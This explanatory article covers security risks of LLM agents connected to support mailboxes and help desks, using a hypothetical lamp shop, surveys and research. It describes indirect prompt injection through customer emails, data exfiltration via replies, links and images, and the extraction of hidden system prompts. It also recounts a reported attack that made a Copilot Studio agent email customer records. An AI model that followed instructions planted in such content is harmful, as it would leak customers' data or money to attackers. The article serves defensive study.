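# LLM agents in email and customer support: the risks of quick deployment without security review

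## What does it mean to connect a language model to email or customer support?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece, or token, at a time. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since early 2023, businesses have also connected them to support mailboxes, website chat windows and help desk ticket queues. In the simplest setups, the model answers questions about delivery times and returns. Many other setups also let it look up an order, change an account or pay a refund.

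Anyone can write to a support address. A stranger's email used to reach either a person or a program that could do very little with it, but now it may reach software with access to customer records and sometimes to money. How much harm a hostile message can do depends on which text reaches the model, which functions the model can trigger, and what ordinary software checks before the system acts. A security review examines those points before launch and after changes to determine what an attacker could make the system do and what would stop it.

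### The parts and the loop

A language model cannot open a mailbox on its own. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) divide an email agent into three components. The LLM interprets a request and proposes the next step. The framework, or harness, is ordinary software that assembles the text the model sees and carries out the steps it proposes. The email service stores the messages and performs the search, draft, send and delete operations.

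A language model is connected to email or customer support through tools, which are functions that the model can call. *Customer support agent*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows how little this requires. Its fictional insurer gives the model one tool for price quotes, which consists of a name, a two-sentence description and a list of five inputs such as the car's make and the driver's age. When a customer asks for a price, the model outputs a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The insurer's code runs the function to calculate the price and adds the result to the conversation. A second call to the model then turns the number into a sentence. To make the assistant more useful, Anthropic suggests adding tools that look up customer information, retrieve order details and cancel orders.

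The deployer also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions for the model. These might give the assistant a name and a tone, list the firm's products and forbid promises that it has no authority to make. The model usually follows these instructions, but the prompt cannot enforce them. Even if it forbids refunds above $50, a customer's message could lead the model to issue a larger one, unless the refund function itself rejects amounts above $50.

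Most support agents also base their answers on text retrieved from a knowledge base of pages and documents. Software compares the customer's question with stored fragments of this text and copies the closest matches into the model's input. This works for return policies but not for information that changes by the hour, such as an account balance, so businesses that start with a question-answering bot tend to add tools later.

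An LLM agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines it as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in code. A reviewer can list the paths through a workflow in advance, but cannot do so for an agent. The article recommends agents' autonomy for trusted environments, and it also names customer support, with meaningful human oversight, as one of the two most promising uses. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because a support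 inbox is about the least trusted environment a business has.

### One email, from arrival to reply

A hypothetical lamp shop with a staff of four illustrates the loop. It receives 80 support emails a day. The owner, who has never written software, spends one evening connecting the shop's mailbox and web store to a model through a no-code platform, which lets users build automations or agents with menus and plain-language instructions. The model has four tools, which let it search and read the whole mailbox, look up orders by the sender's email address, issue store-credit codes of up to $150, and send replies. The store's software enforces the $150 limit per code, but every other rule about credit exists only in the system prompt, which tells the model to offer credit for damaged or missing goods. The order tool treats the sender's email address as proof of identity.

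A customer emails to report that her desk lamp came with a cracked shade, and her message starts a run. The platform combines the system prompt, the descriptions of the four tools and the text of her email, and sends them to the model as one input. The model outputs a request to look up orders for her address. The platform performs the lookup with the shop's own credentials and appends the result to the input: one brass lamp, $89, delivered the day before. The second call, with this longer input, produces a request to search the mailbox for earlier complaints from her, and the search finds none. The third call produces a request for an $89 credit code, and the fourth a request to send her a reply with the code and an apology. The fifth produces no tool request, so the platform ends the run without anyone at the shop having read her email or the reply.

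Wu and colleagues write down what an email agent has to go on at each step *t* of such a run:

Cₜ = ⟨P, I, Mₜ, Ω⟩

P is the system prompt, I is the user's instruction, Mₜ is the mailbox content the agent has retrieved by that point, and Ω is the set of tools. From this context the model infers the current situation, then either selects an email operation or falls back on a refusal or a plain answer. In the paper's examples, I comes from the mailbox's owner, who has just typed a request, such as one to find last week's invoice. At the lamp shop, nobody types a request for each run. The owner wrote her instructions once, and since then a stranger's email starts each run and supplies the only new text in it.

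### Four ways to build it

The lamp shop took one of four common routes. The choice of route largely settles who could find a flaw before an outsider does.

| Route | Who usually builds it | What access it gets | Who could review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in an existing support product | A support manager with administrator rights | Incoming messages and help pages from the start; orders and refunds once someone connects them | The vendor for the product, the administrator for the settings |
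| Website chatbot plugin | The site's owner or web designer | Text from the site; sometimes order lookup, calendars or custom functions | The plugin's maker for the code, the site owner for what the dashboard shows |
| No-code platform | Whoever has the problem to solve | Any account that this person can sign in to | Often only the builder, who alone knows the combination |
| Custom code | Developers, in-house or hired | Whatever their functions can reach | Other developers and outside testers, who can read all of it |

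The easiest way to connect a language model is to turn on a feature in an existing product. Zendesk (2025), which makes help-desk software, announced on 31 July that its AI agents could now write full replies to email, where they had previously sent links to help articles. It included the feature in all its Suite and Support plans and promised a launch "in just a few clicks". According to Zendesk's *Creating an AI agent to automatically resolve customer issues*, an administrator picks a brand, and its knowledge base connects automatically. The administrator then enters a name, one or two sentences about the company, a tone of voice and a language, and clicks to activate. The email instructions twice include an optional test of whether the agent responds as expected.

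Other products of this kind have more access to a business's data and systems. Sher's *Deploy Fin AI Agent over email* describes the equivalent steps for Fin, an agent made by the support-software company Intercom. Fin can draw on public articles, PDFs and previous conversations, which include text written by customers. An administrator can add procedures that cancel an order or refund a subscription, and can attach conditions to them, such as requiring that the order has not yet left the warehouse. By default, Fin replies to everyone on the email thread. Once set live with one button, it immediately starts answering new messages that match the administrator's audience rules. The administrator can inspect all of these settings, but generally not the vendor's own code or the full text that reaches the model.

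A chatbot plugin is an add-on that places a chatbot on a website. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 of these plugins, which use two designs, and describes their typical users as non-expert website builders. Plugins for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, send each visitor's message from the site's own server to the model provider, and the site owner pays the provider directly. The other plugins route messages through the plugin company, which manages access to the model and charges a periodic fee. In both designs, the builder writes a system prompt and chooses a model. Many plugins add tools for calendars, web search or order tracking, and a few can run custom code on the site's server. To fill the knowledge base, most plugins crawl the site, strip out the layout and keep all visible text, regardless of who wrote it.

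Kaya and colleagues also tried a sample of deployed chatbots. Of the 162 visible on their sites, 37 did not work, 13 of them because the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. An owner who has not noticed that the chatbot stopped working has probably not had the site's security reviewed either.

On a no-code platform, the builder assembles an agent from parts made by other companies. She signs in to the mailbox and the store and approves each connection. Approval is quick. To link Zendesk's advanced agent to a help desk, for example, an administrator clicks "Allow" in a browser tab. The mailbox provider, the store and the platform may each have examined their own product carefully, but none of them has examined the agent that connects them, because it exists only in the builder's account.

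Custom code gives the builder the most control. Developers write each tool themselves, so they can include an authorization check, which is ordinary code outside the model that tests whether a given person is allowed to take an action or access a record. Colleagues can also review the code. But someone has to add the checks and arrange the review, and a single developer who adapts a tutorial over a few days may have no more reviewers than the lamp shop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, divides responsibility for an agent among model developers, deployers, tool providers and users, who each control different layers. On the first three routes, this division means that no single party sees the whole system unless someone makes a deliberate effort to do so.

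### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

All four routes produce text that the model continues. Some of that text comes from the business. The rest may be untrusted content, meaning any text that someone outside the business can write, such as an email, a ticket or a product review. Prompt injection is untrusted content that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, for instance in a website's chat window. In indirect injection, the attacker places the instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, a document or a ticket. An attack emailed to the lamp shop is a borderline case, since the sender is in a sense the person the agent is serving, but it is usually classified as indirect because email is treated as content.

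Kaya and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by the parties involved. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get past the model provider's safeguards. Prompt injection also involves the business that built the application, whose instructions the attacker subverts. The injected request can look harmless, and whether it does damage depends on what the application is for and what it can do.

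Web developers who hear the term tend to think of SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language of database commands, and a vulnerable website builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it. If the visitor enters a fragment of SQL where the site expected a surname, the database may execute it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the surname as a command.

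David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 after noticing security professionals compare the two attacks. He argues that the comparison is misleading. A database engine treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, and parameterised queries enforce the difference. A language model has no separate place for data and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If an applicant hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, the model uses that instruction in its prediction the same way it uses the recruiter's request.

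Software that calls a model labels each message with a role: "system" for the deployer, "user" for the customer, and "tool" for results that come back from a function. Model makers then train the model to rank the deployer's messages above the others, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. This is a learned preference, and it works only as well as the labels. In the sample code of Anthropic's tutorial, the system prompt contains only the assistant's name and role. The company facts and the rule against unauthorised promises go in the first "user" message, under the same label as everything the customer types.

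The preference does have some effect. Wu and colleagues point out that an injected command has to compete with the system prompt and the user's task, and that safety training makes models more likely to refuse a blunt request to send private mail to a stranger. An attack may therefore fail many times before it works. David C objects that each defence of this kind imposes a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap. He hedges because his argument rests on how present models work, but a business that installs an agent this year will be using one of those models.

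He proposes that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the person asking and is tricked into using them on that person's behalf. For example, the agent that reads a lamp customer's email is allowed to search the shop's mailbox, which the customer has no right to do. On this view, the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes succeed and ask what an attacker could do if they controlled the agent's tools directly.

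### The lethal trifecta in the lamp shop

An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a post of 16 June. An attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can try to make it fetch the data and send it out. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without external communication the data cannot be sent out, and if outsiders cannot write anything the model reads, an attacker cannot give it instructions.

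The lamp shop's agent has all three:

- Private data: the order records and the whole mailbox, which holds customers' home addresses, supplier prices, letters to the accountant about wages and password-reset messages for the shop's other accounts.
- Untrusted content: each of the 80 emails that arrive every day, and every older message that a mailbox search brings up.
- A way to send data out: the reply tool, and any link or image that a reply contains.

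The mailbox appears twice on that list because it holds private information and also receives messages from strangers. Links and images are less obvious as outbound channels, meaning routes by which an agent can send data outside. A web address can contain text, and when a mail program loads an image from that address, or a reader clicks the link, the text goes to whoever runs the server. Willison considers the possible routes of this kind almost limitless.

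The agent needed only one email and one order to answer the complaint about the cracked shade. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a system only the access its task requires. The owner instead gave the agent access to the whole mailbox because that was the permission shown on the screen.

Her fourth tool, which issues credit codes, creates a risk outside the trifecta. A message that gets the model to issue a code takes money from the shop without requiring any private data. The store's software caps each code at $150 but does not limit how many are issued, so one full-value code for each of the day's 80 emails would come to $12,000. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre classes this sort of problem as "excessive agency". The term comes from OWASP, a foundation that catalogues common software flaws, and describes a system with more power to act than is safe when its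 output goes wrong, whether through an attack or an ordinary mistake by the model.

When researchers report a data-theft flaw in a commercial assistant, the vendor usually fixes it quickly by closing the route the data left by. Willison adds that vendors can't help users who combine tools themselves, as the owner of the lamp shop did. Before switching the agent on, she sent it ten typical complaints from her own address, and it handled them all well.

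## How common is deployment without a security review?

The owner of the lamp shop launched her agent without showing it to anyone else. It is hard to say how many businesses do the same, because surveys instead ask whether a company has an approval process, whether its security staff know which agents exist, or whether it has a written policy. The answers suggest that large companies commonly have at least one agent that their security team did not examine before launch. We can learn much less from them about the share of all agents that went unexamined, and almost nothing about small firms.

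### What IBM's approval figure counts

Only 38% of the organisations in IBM's latest yearly study of data breaches required IT approval before deploying AI, down from 45% a year earlier, according to *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Security Management. This widely repeated figure covers 602 organisations around the world, all of which had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed it.

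That wording is looser than the original. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the IBM report, gives the item as "strict approval processes for AI deployments" and does not mention an IT department. The same item appeared a year earlier in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which makes clear that the 45% is a share of the organisations that already had AI governance policies. Only 37% of the sample had them, so about 100 of the 600 organisations, or 17%, reported strict approval processes.

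Neither Security Management nor ComplexDiscovery states the denominator for 2026. If IBM used the same one as before, the 38% applies only to the 32% of organisations with finished policies, which is about 73 of 602, or 12%. If every organisation answered, the figure is 38% of the whole sample. IBM has been unclear about this before. *What data leaders need to know* says that only 37% of organisations in the 2025 data had approval processes or oversight mechanisms, but 37% was the share with governance policies of any kind.

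The drop from 45% to 38% is weak evidence that companies have become less careful. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the drop does not show that any particular company changed its practice. On the narrower denominator, the comparison is between about 222 organisations and about 193, and even random samples of those sizes could differ by nine points by chance. These samples are not random. According to ComplexDiscovery, the researchers choose organisations by judgment and consider the result tilted towards companies with mature security programmes. That tilt probably makes the approval figure too high for companies in general, while sampling only breached organisations may make it too low.

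Most of the other items on IBM's list fell by a similar amount. Employee training on AI risks went from 36% to 30%, and regular audits for unapproved AI went from 34% to 29%. The exception was adversarial testing, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses, which rose from 22% to 25%. This is the item closest to a security review, but it was still rare in 2025, when 22% of the organisations with policies was about 8% of the whole sample.

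### What the missing access controls show

The other much-quoted IBM figure is more reliable. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five organisations had a breach involving an AI model or application, and that 92% of those (about 116 of 126) lacked proper AI access controls. The 2025 figure was 97% (about 76 of 78). Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) lists the missing controls as role-based access (permissions tied to a person's job), multifactor authentication, and similar measures.

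The 92% should be compared with the rate among organisations that had no AI-related breach. Across the whole 2026 sample, 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI-related breach also lacked such controls. The large gap between a half and 92% could arise because access controls prevent breaches, or because people who have just investigated a breach are quicker to notice what they were missing.

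These controls would not have helped the lamp shop much. Multifactor authentication checks who is logging in, and a stranger who emails a support address never logs in. Prompt injection accounted for 17% of the AI incidents in IBM's 2025 data, or about 13 organisations. In 2026 the most common causes were misconfigured cloud services and compromised plug-ins, applications and APIs (the interfaces through which programs connect), with each category at 27%. A reviewer could look for both without specialist knowledge of language models.

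### Four surveys that ask about approval or discovery

IBM's questions cover AI of every kind. Three other surveys cover agents specifically, and a fourth covers AI projects that departments run themselves. Shadow AI Watch, a site about unapproved AI use, reports a survey by the software vendor Gravitee. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announces its own survey in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* (Sivesind, 2026) covers research by AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. *AI rewrites breach economics, hits BFSI and energy sectors hardest* (Kumari, 2026) cites a March survey by the consulting and accounting firm EY.

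| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, via Shadow AI Watch | Gravitee | 919 people in leadership and technical roles; separately, 750 technology executives in the US and UK | 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, which sells agent security | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% discovered previously unknown agents in the past year |
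| AvePoint, via Sivesind | AvePoint | 750 enterprise leaders on several continents | More than 21% cannot detect unapproved agents |
| EY, via Kumari | EY | Technology leaders | 52% of department-level AI initiatives lack formal approval or oversight |

The Gravitee figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Shadow AI Watch presents the 14.4% as a share of agents. But Gravitee surveyed people, and the average organisation in its data manages 37 agents, so respondents seem unlikely to have checked each one. The figure may instead be the share of respondents who said that *all* their agents had full approval. If each of the remaining organisations had fully approved 30 of its 37 agents, about 84% of all agents would have had full approval, and the survey would still have produced 14.4%. The other 85.6% also includes agents with partial approval and agents that a team other than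 security had approved.

The Cloud Security Alliance's headline, that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, also differs from its survey question. The 82% are respondents who had *discovered* previously unknown agents in the past year, and half of them (41% of the sample) had done so more than once. Companies that look harder will find more agents, so the figure partly reflects how hard they looked. Even so, a security team cannot have reviewed an agent before launch if it did not know the agent existed. The 82% is therefore the best evidence here that unreviewed launches are common, in the sense that most of the organisations surveyed have had at least one. The figure does not distinguish an organisation with a single forgotten script from one with fifty live agents.

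Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation and scripts (51%) and in LLM platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%). Forty percent found them in subscription software with built-in automation, a category that would include a help desk's own AI feature.

AvePoint's respondents were assessing their own ability to detect unapproved AI. The share who said they could not detect unapproved tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year, and more than 21% said they could not detect unapproved agents. Sivesind reads this as a rapid loss of visibility, though some companies may have realised that they never had much. The other four-fifths may be overestimating their ability to detect agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents, and 82% had recently found agents they did not know about,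 so at least half must be in both groups.

EY's 52% figure is relevant here because its category of department-level initiatives would include an agent that a support manager sets up for her own team. Kumari does not give the sample size or explain how EY counted initiatives. EY also found that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, but a company can skip exhaustive vetting and still spend an afternoon working out what a hostile email could do.

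In a Darktrace survey of more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries, 92% were concerned about the security implications of using agents across the workforce (*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Darktrace sells security products, so it has reason to publish a high number. But if the figure is even roughly right, many of the people who could review these agents already want to.

### Long delays and unknown agents in the same companies

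AvePoint found that nearly nine in ten companies had delayed AI deployments, by almost six months on average, because of concerns about data security and governance. This seems to contradict its other results, because it suggests that companies are not skipping their checks.

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. IBM asked about a standing approval process, while AvePoint asked about delays, and a company that held back one project counts as having delayed even if it went ahead with a dozen others. The samples also differ, since every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, while AvePoint surveyed enterprise leaders generally.

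The two results can also describe the same company. An AI project that needs a new contract or a large budget goes through purchasing and legal departments, where someone will probably involve security, and it may then wait for half a year. But a support manager can turn on a feature in software the company already pays for without asking anyone. Chris Radkowski of the software company Pathlock, whom Sivesind quotes, says that workers will not wait for IT and will connect AI tools directly to corporate email, often without the security team's knowledge. One of Gravitee's respondents described something similar: "we have all been using our own personal accounts with the agents." If these accounts are typical, a slow official route may increase the number of agents that nobody reviews, though none of the surveys tests this.

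### Approval is not a review

Suppose the support manager at a furniture retailer with 300 employees asks IT to turn on the AI agent in the help-desk software. An administrator confirms that the vendor is on the approved list and that the contract covers customer data, then enables the feature. The retailer can truthfully tell a surveyor that IT approved the agent, even though nobody has asked whether one customer's email could make the agent look up another customer's order.

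An agent can also be reviewed without formal approval, as when a developer at a company with no approval process spends two days attacking her own agent before launch. But ticking a box takes far less work, so approval without review is probably much more common. Figures on approval therefore probably overstate how often anyone examines an agent from an attacker's point of view. ComplexDiscovery ends its analysis with more revealing questions for a company that has just approved an AI deployment, including who reviewed it and what data it touches.

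The sponsors, on the other hand, benefit if readers conclude that agents are out of control. IBM sells identity and encryption products. Token Security paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. These interests affect which questions get asked and which answers end up in a headline, but they don't make the numbers false.

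Reported incident rates depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Among IBM's breached organisations, 21% reported a security incident involving an AI model or application. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65% of respondents had experienced an agent-related incident within a year, and Gravitee and AvePoint both found about 88%. IBM's rate is by far the lowest, although one would expect breached organisations to have the highest. Gravitee included suspected incidents, and Shadow AI Watch lists among its examples agents that acted on outdated information, which many companies would call a bug. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, no respondent reported an incident without material business impact, which is hard to believe because most security incidents are minor.

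### No separate figures for support desks or small firms

Neither these results nor the adoption figures that tend to accompany them separate customer support or email from other uses of AI. Shadow AI Watch cites an October 2025 survey by Zapier, which runs a no-code platform, in which 72% of 525 US enterprise leaders said their companies were using or testing agents. It also cites a PwC survey of 1,000 US business leaders in which 79% reported some level of adoption. Kumari reports on a smaller survey by the data-security company Kiteworks, in which more than half of 225 organisations already had agents in production. By contrast, the security company Netskope found in August 2025 that only 5.5% of organisations had users running agents built with popular developer frameworks on the organisation's own machines.

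The gap between 5.5% and 79% comes mostly from different definitions of "agent" and "adoption". Zapier counted a pilot in one team as adoption, whereas Netskope looked for a particular kind of custom code. Netskope's count would miss an agent that a support manager enables inside a help-desk product. Such an agent would also be the easiest kind to acquire without noticing. The research firm Gartner forecast in August 2025 that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. That forecast covers the software on sale, so it is weak evidence of how many businesses will turn the agents on.

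Small businesses are even harder to find in this evidence. The breaches in IBM's 2026 sample each exposed at least 2,590 records, and most respondents in the other surveys were technology executives, enterprise leaders or security professionals. These surveys can only reach firms large enough to employ such people. The lamp shop has no IT department to approve or refuse the new agent. If a researcher had asked whether the person in charge of IT had approved it, the owner could truthfully have said yes, because the owner fills that role.

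## Why are these integrations built without hostile messages in mind?

The lamp shop's owner had tested her agent only on ten typical complaints. Suppose a friend had then shown her an eleventh email that made the agent issue store credit to a stranger. If she had been surprised and spent another evening fixing the problem, she would have lacked only knowledge. If she had answered that the platform surely takes care of such things, the problem would have been a lack of ownership, where everyone assumes the work belongs to someone else. If she had understood the email but launched anyway, because 80 messages a day were waiting and nothing bad had happened yet, she would have lacked an incentive, which training would not provide.

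Threat modelling means using a system's design to work out what an attacker could make it do. There are at least seven common explanations for why builders skip it, some with stronger evidence than others.

| Explanation | What is lacking | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Builders test with cooperative messages | Knowledge | Good: interviews and a count of public test files |
| They take the system prompt for an enforced rule | Knowledge | Good on what they write, thin on what they believe |
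| Consent screens and menus hide how much access they grant | Knowledge | Opinion only |
| They read a known vendor's name as security approval | Ownership | Indirect: interviews with independent developers |
| Support or marketing owns the project | Ownership | Indirect: research on other kinds of software |
| A new feature in an approved product triggers no review | Ownership | Indirect: surveys that found unknown agents |
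| Cost savings reward speed | Incentive | Fairly good: interviews and surveys on priorities |

### Testing with the messages that customers send

Ten good replies are weak evidence even about ordinary customers. If an agent mishandles a share *p* of ordinary messages, the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For ten messages the bound is 26%, so the owner's test is compatible with an agent that mishandles 21 of the day's 80 emails. A hundred clean results are much better:

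(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03

That limits the failure rate to about 3%, or two or three emails a day, if later emails resemble the ones in the test.

An attacker's emails do not resemble ordinary complaints. The attacker tries unusual messages, watches how the agent responds and rewrites them. Testing the agent on ordinary complaints, however many, therefore cannot establish an upper limit on how often an attacker's messages will succeed.

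Adding hostile messages to the test gives the owner only limited assurance. Suppose the owner collects 100 known injection texts and the agent resists them all. The upper bound on the attack success rate is again 3% per message, for texts of that kind. If the true rate were that high, 100 further attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can easily send 100 messages, far more than a customer would send about a cracked lampshade. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they are not. A model that refuses one wording may refuse all its close variants, which helps the shop, but an attacker who learns from each reply will get better.

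Professional teams also rely heavily on cooperative messages to evaluate their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents serving real users, at companies from start-ups to global enterprises. Fifteen teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Four of the other five built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Very few past customers were attacking the company, so a test set made from their tickets contains very few attacks.

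Public code has a similar gap. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from other users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found conventional software tests in 87% of the projects and some kind of security or safety test in 61%. Only eight projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

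That 5% somewhat overstates the neglect. Many of the projects are coding tools, and Dai and colleagues identified a possible path from untrusted content to a sensitive action in only 45 of the 157. Ordinary security tests can also cover hostile messages. A test confirming that an agent cannot open a forbidden website covers any message that tries to send it there. Still, even if all eight projects with injection tests were among the 45, the other 37 would have a possible path and no visible injection test. Companies may keep their tests private, and a test file in a repository does not prove that the protection works.

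Microsoft tests its own AI products by attacking them, a practice called red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), lists eight lessons from this work. One is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark tests a system for known failures, whereas a red team looks for new ones. Another is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, which is discouraging for a shop owner with little time to spend on it.

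### Rules written into the prompt

Builders who do anticipate hostile messages often add a sentence to the system prompt to deal with them. Pan and colleagues found that the longest prompts, some over 10,000 tokens, typically belonged to agents that served outside clients and needed extensive guardrails.

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) call the system prompt the main control mechanism available to product teams. They analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed most of these prompts. The researchers' software classified 58% of the words as instructions about tools and only 0.2% as text about the boundary between the deployer's instructions and everyone else's text. The 0.2% figure is probably too low, because the software gives each paragraph a single topic and so misses a warning inside a paragraph about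 something else.

A separate search for particular defences found at least one at 35 of the 62 vendors. By subtraction, about 20 of those 35 had only an instruction to keep the prompt secret, and their prompts leaked anyway. The other 15 or so had something more. Most of these companies sell AI products, so a small business's prompt probably contains fewer defences.

Instructions of this kind often fail. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build by adding their own instructions, files and tools. Attempts to extract the hidden instructions from the most popular ones succeeded more than 80% of the time.

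None of this proves that builders believe the prompt is enforced. OpenAI and Anthropic also write such rules, and both know how their models work. A rule in the prompt takes almost no effort to add and sometimes helps, so an expert may include one without relying on it. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a builder who seems to have held the mistaken belief. The builder had told a custom GPT not to leak its instructions or its knowledge files, and complained that "it's still revealing those things". We can't tell from one complaint how common the belief is, but it is at least easy to correct, since this builder noticed the problem after one failed instruction.

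### What builders know about attacks

The study whose participants most resemble the lamp shop's owner comes from China. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people who had built at least one agent outside any company, only one of whom had a background in security or privacy. When discussing security, the builders talked mostly about harmful content and wrong answers. They knew little about attacks on the agent itself and protected their products with improvised safeguards and no formal process.

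Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants had learned about risk from their own experience and from user feedback. Like cooperative testing, this misses attacks, because users complain about rude or mistaken answers, while an attacker who has found a way in has no reason to report it. The study recruited most of its participants through social media, and builders found that way tend to make things like résumé helpers and AI companions, so the results apply only loosely to a business that connects an LLM agent to its mailbox.

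A closer match is a small German company whose system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses language models to turn them into market reports. The system runs on Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building business software with little code. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, diagrammed the system's 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, and applied three published threat-modelling methods to the parts that use language models. Seven members of the development team then read the results and answered a survey. They named prompt injection, which one of them called "a real eye-opener", among the most valuable findings.

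The sample is small, with seven people at one firm, and some of the paper's authors work there. But this was a professional team whose product depended on reading other people's email, and at least one member had not anticipated the problem.

A published method might not have revealed it either. One of the three methods, a framework by Gülen and colleagues (2024) for AI services, produced no prompt-injection threats. None of the three flagged excessive agency, the problem with the lamp shop's credit-code tool. So the gap in knowledge extends to the methods a conscientious builder would use.

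Hiring a programmer may not protect an integration from hostile messages if the client has never heard of prompt injection and so doesn't ask about it. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Danilova and colleagues (2021) in which freelance developers missed well-known vulnerabilities unless the client explicitly asked about security.

Beginners may not feel they are missing anything. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compared people with different levels of programming experience who build software by describing it to an AI, a practice known as vibe coding. Non-developers more often let the AI write all the code, but people at every level held similar views of its quality. The paper presents this as a shared awareness of the code's strengths and limits. Their views could also be similar because some of them never looked closely enough to form a different one.

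The claim that consent screens and no-code menus hide the extent of access is plausible, but it rests on opinion. At the lamp shop, the screen did show that the agent would get the whole mailbox, but it offered no narrower option. Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security gives a different reason in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), a report from the Black Hat security conference. He thinks people give AI access to everything because they expect it to do anything. If he is right, a clearer screen would change little. A researcher could test the two explanations by asking builders, just after they click "Allow", what their agent can now read, then offering them a narrower permission that takes no extra effort and seeing whether they choose it.

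### Firms with security teams fail too

Companies with security departments make the same mistake, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. At the same conference, researchers from the security company Zenity presented successful attacks on products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Salesforce and the coding-tool maker Cursor. In one attack, they built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's no-code Copilot Studio, copying the design of a bot used by the consulting firm McKinsey, and got it to email them customer records. SC Media reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw so that those particular prompts no longer worked. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury expects that rewording the same instructions will get around the fix.

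These failures show that expertise is not enough, but it may still help. Researchers attack famous products because many people use them, and they rarely present attacks on small businesses. A fair test would have beginners and experienced developers build agents for the same task, then attack both sets of agents.

The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that experience leads teams to restrict their agents. Some agents could read but not write, some needed a person's approval at critical steps, and one had only the access rights of the employee using it. In the accompanying survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams interviewed still put quality and correctness ahead of security, even though 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data.

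The teams limited what their agents could do largely because language models are unreliable. An agent that cannot issue refunds will not issue one by mistake or for an attacker. Experienced builders therefore get some protection from attacks without having thought much about attackers, but the lamp shop's owner is not in the habit of limiting agents this way.

This protection may not last. Just over half of the surveyed agents' users were employees, whom a company has some reason to trust, and Pan and colleagues consider systematic security an open problem as agents move into riskier settings outside the company. Their sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and projects that reached real users, so it probably shows better practice than is typical.

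### When everyone thinks it is someone else's job

Large companies usually employ someone who knows about prompt injection. One reason they still fail to plan for hostile messages is that this person is not in charge of the agent.

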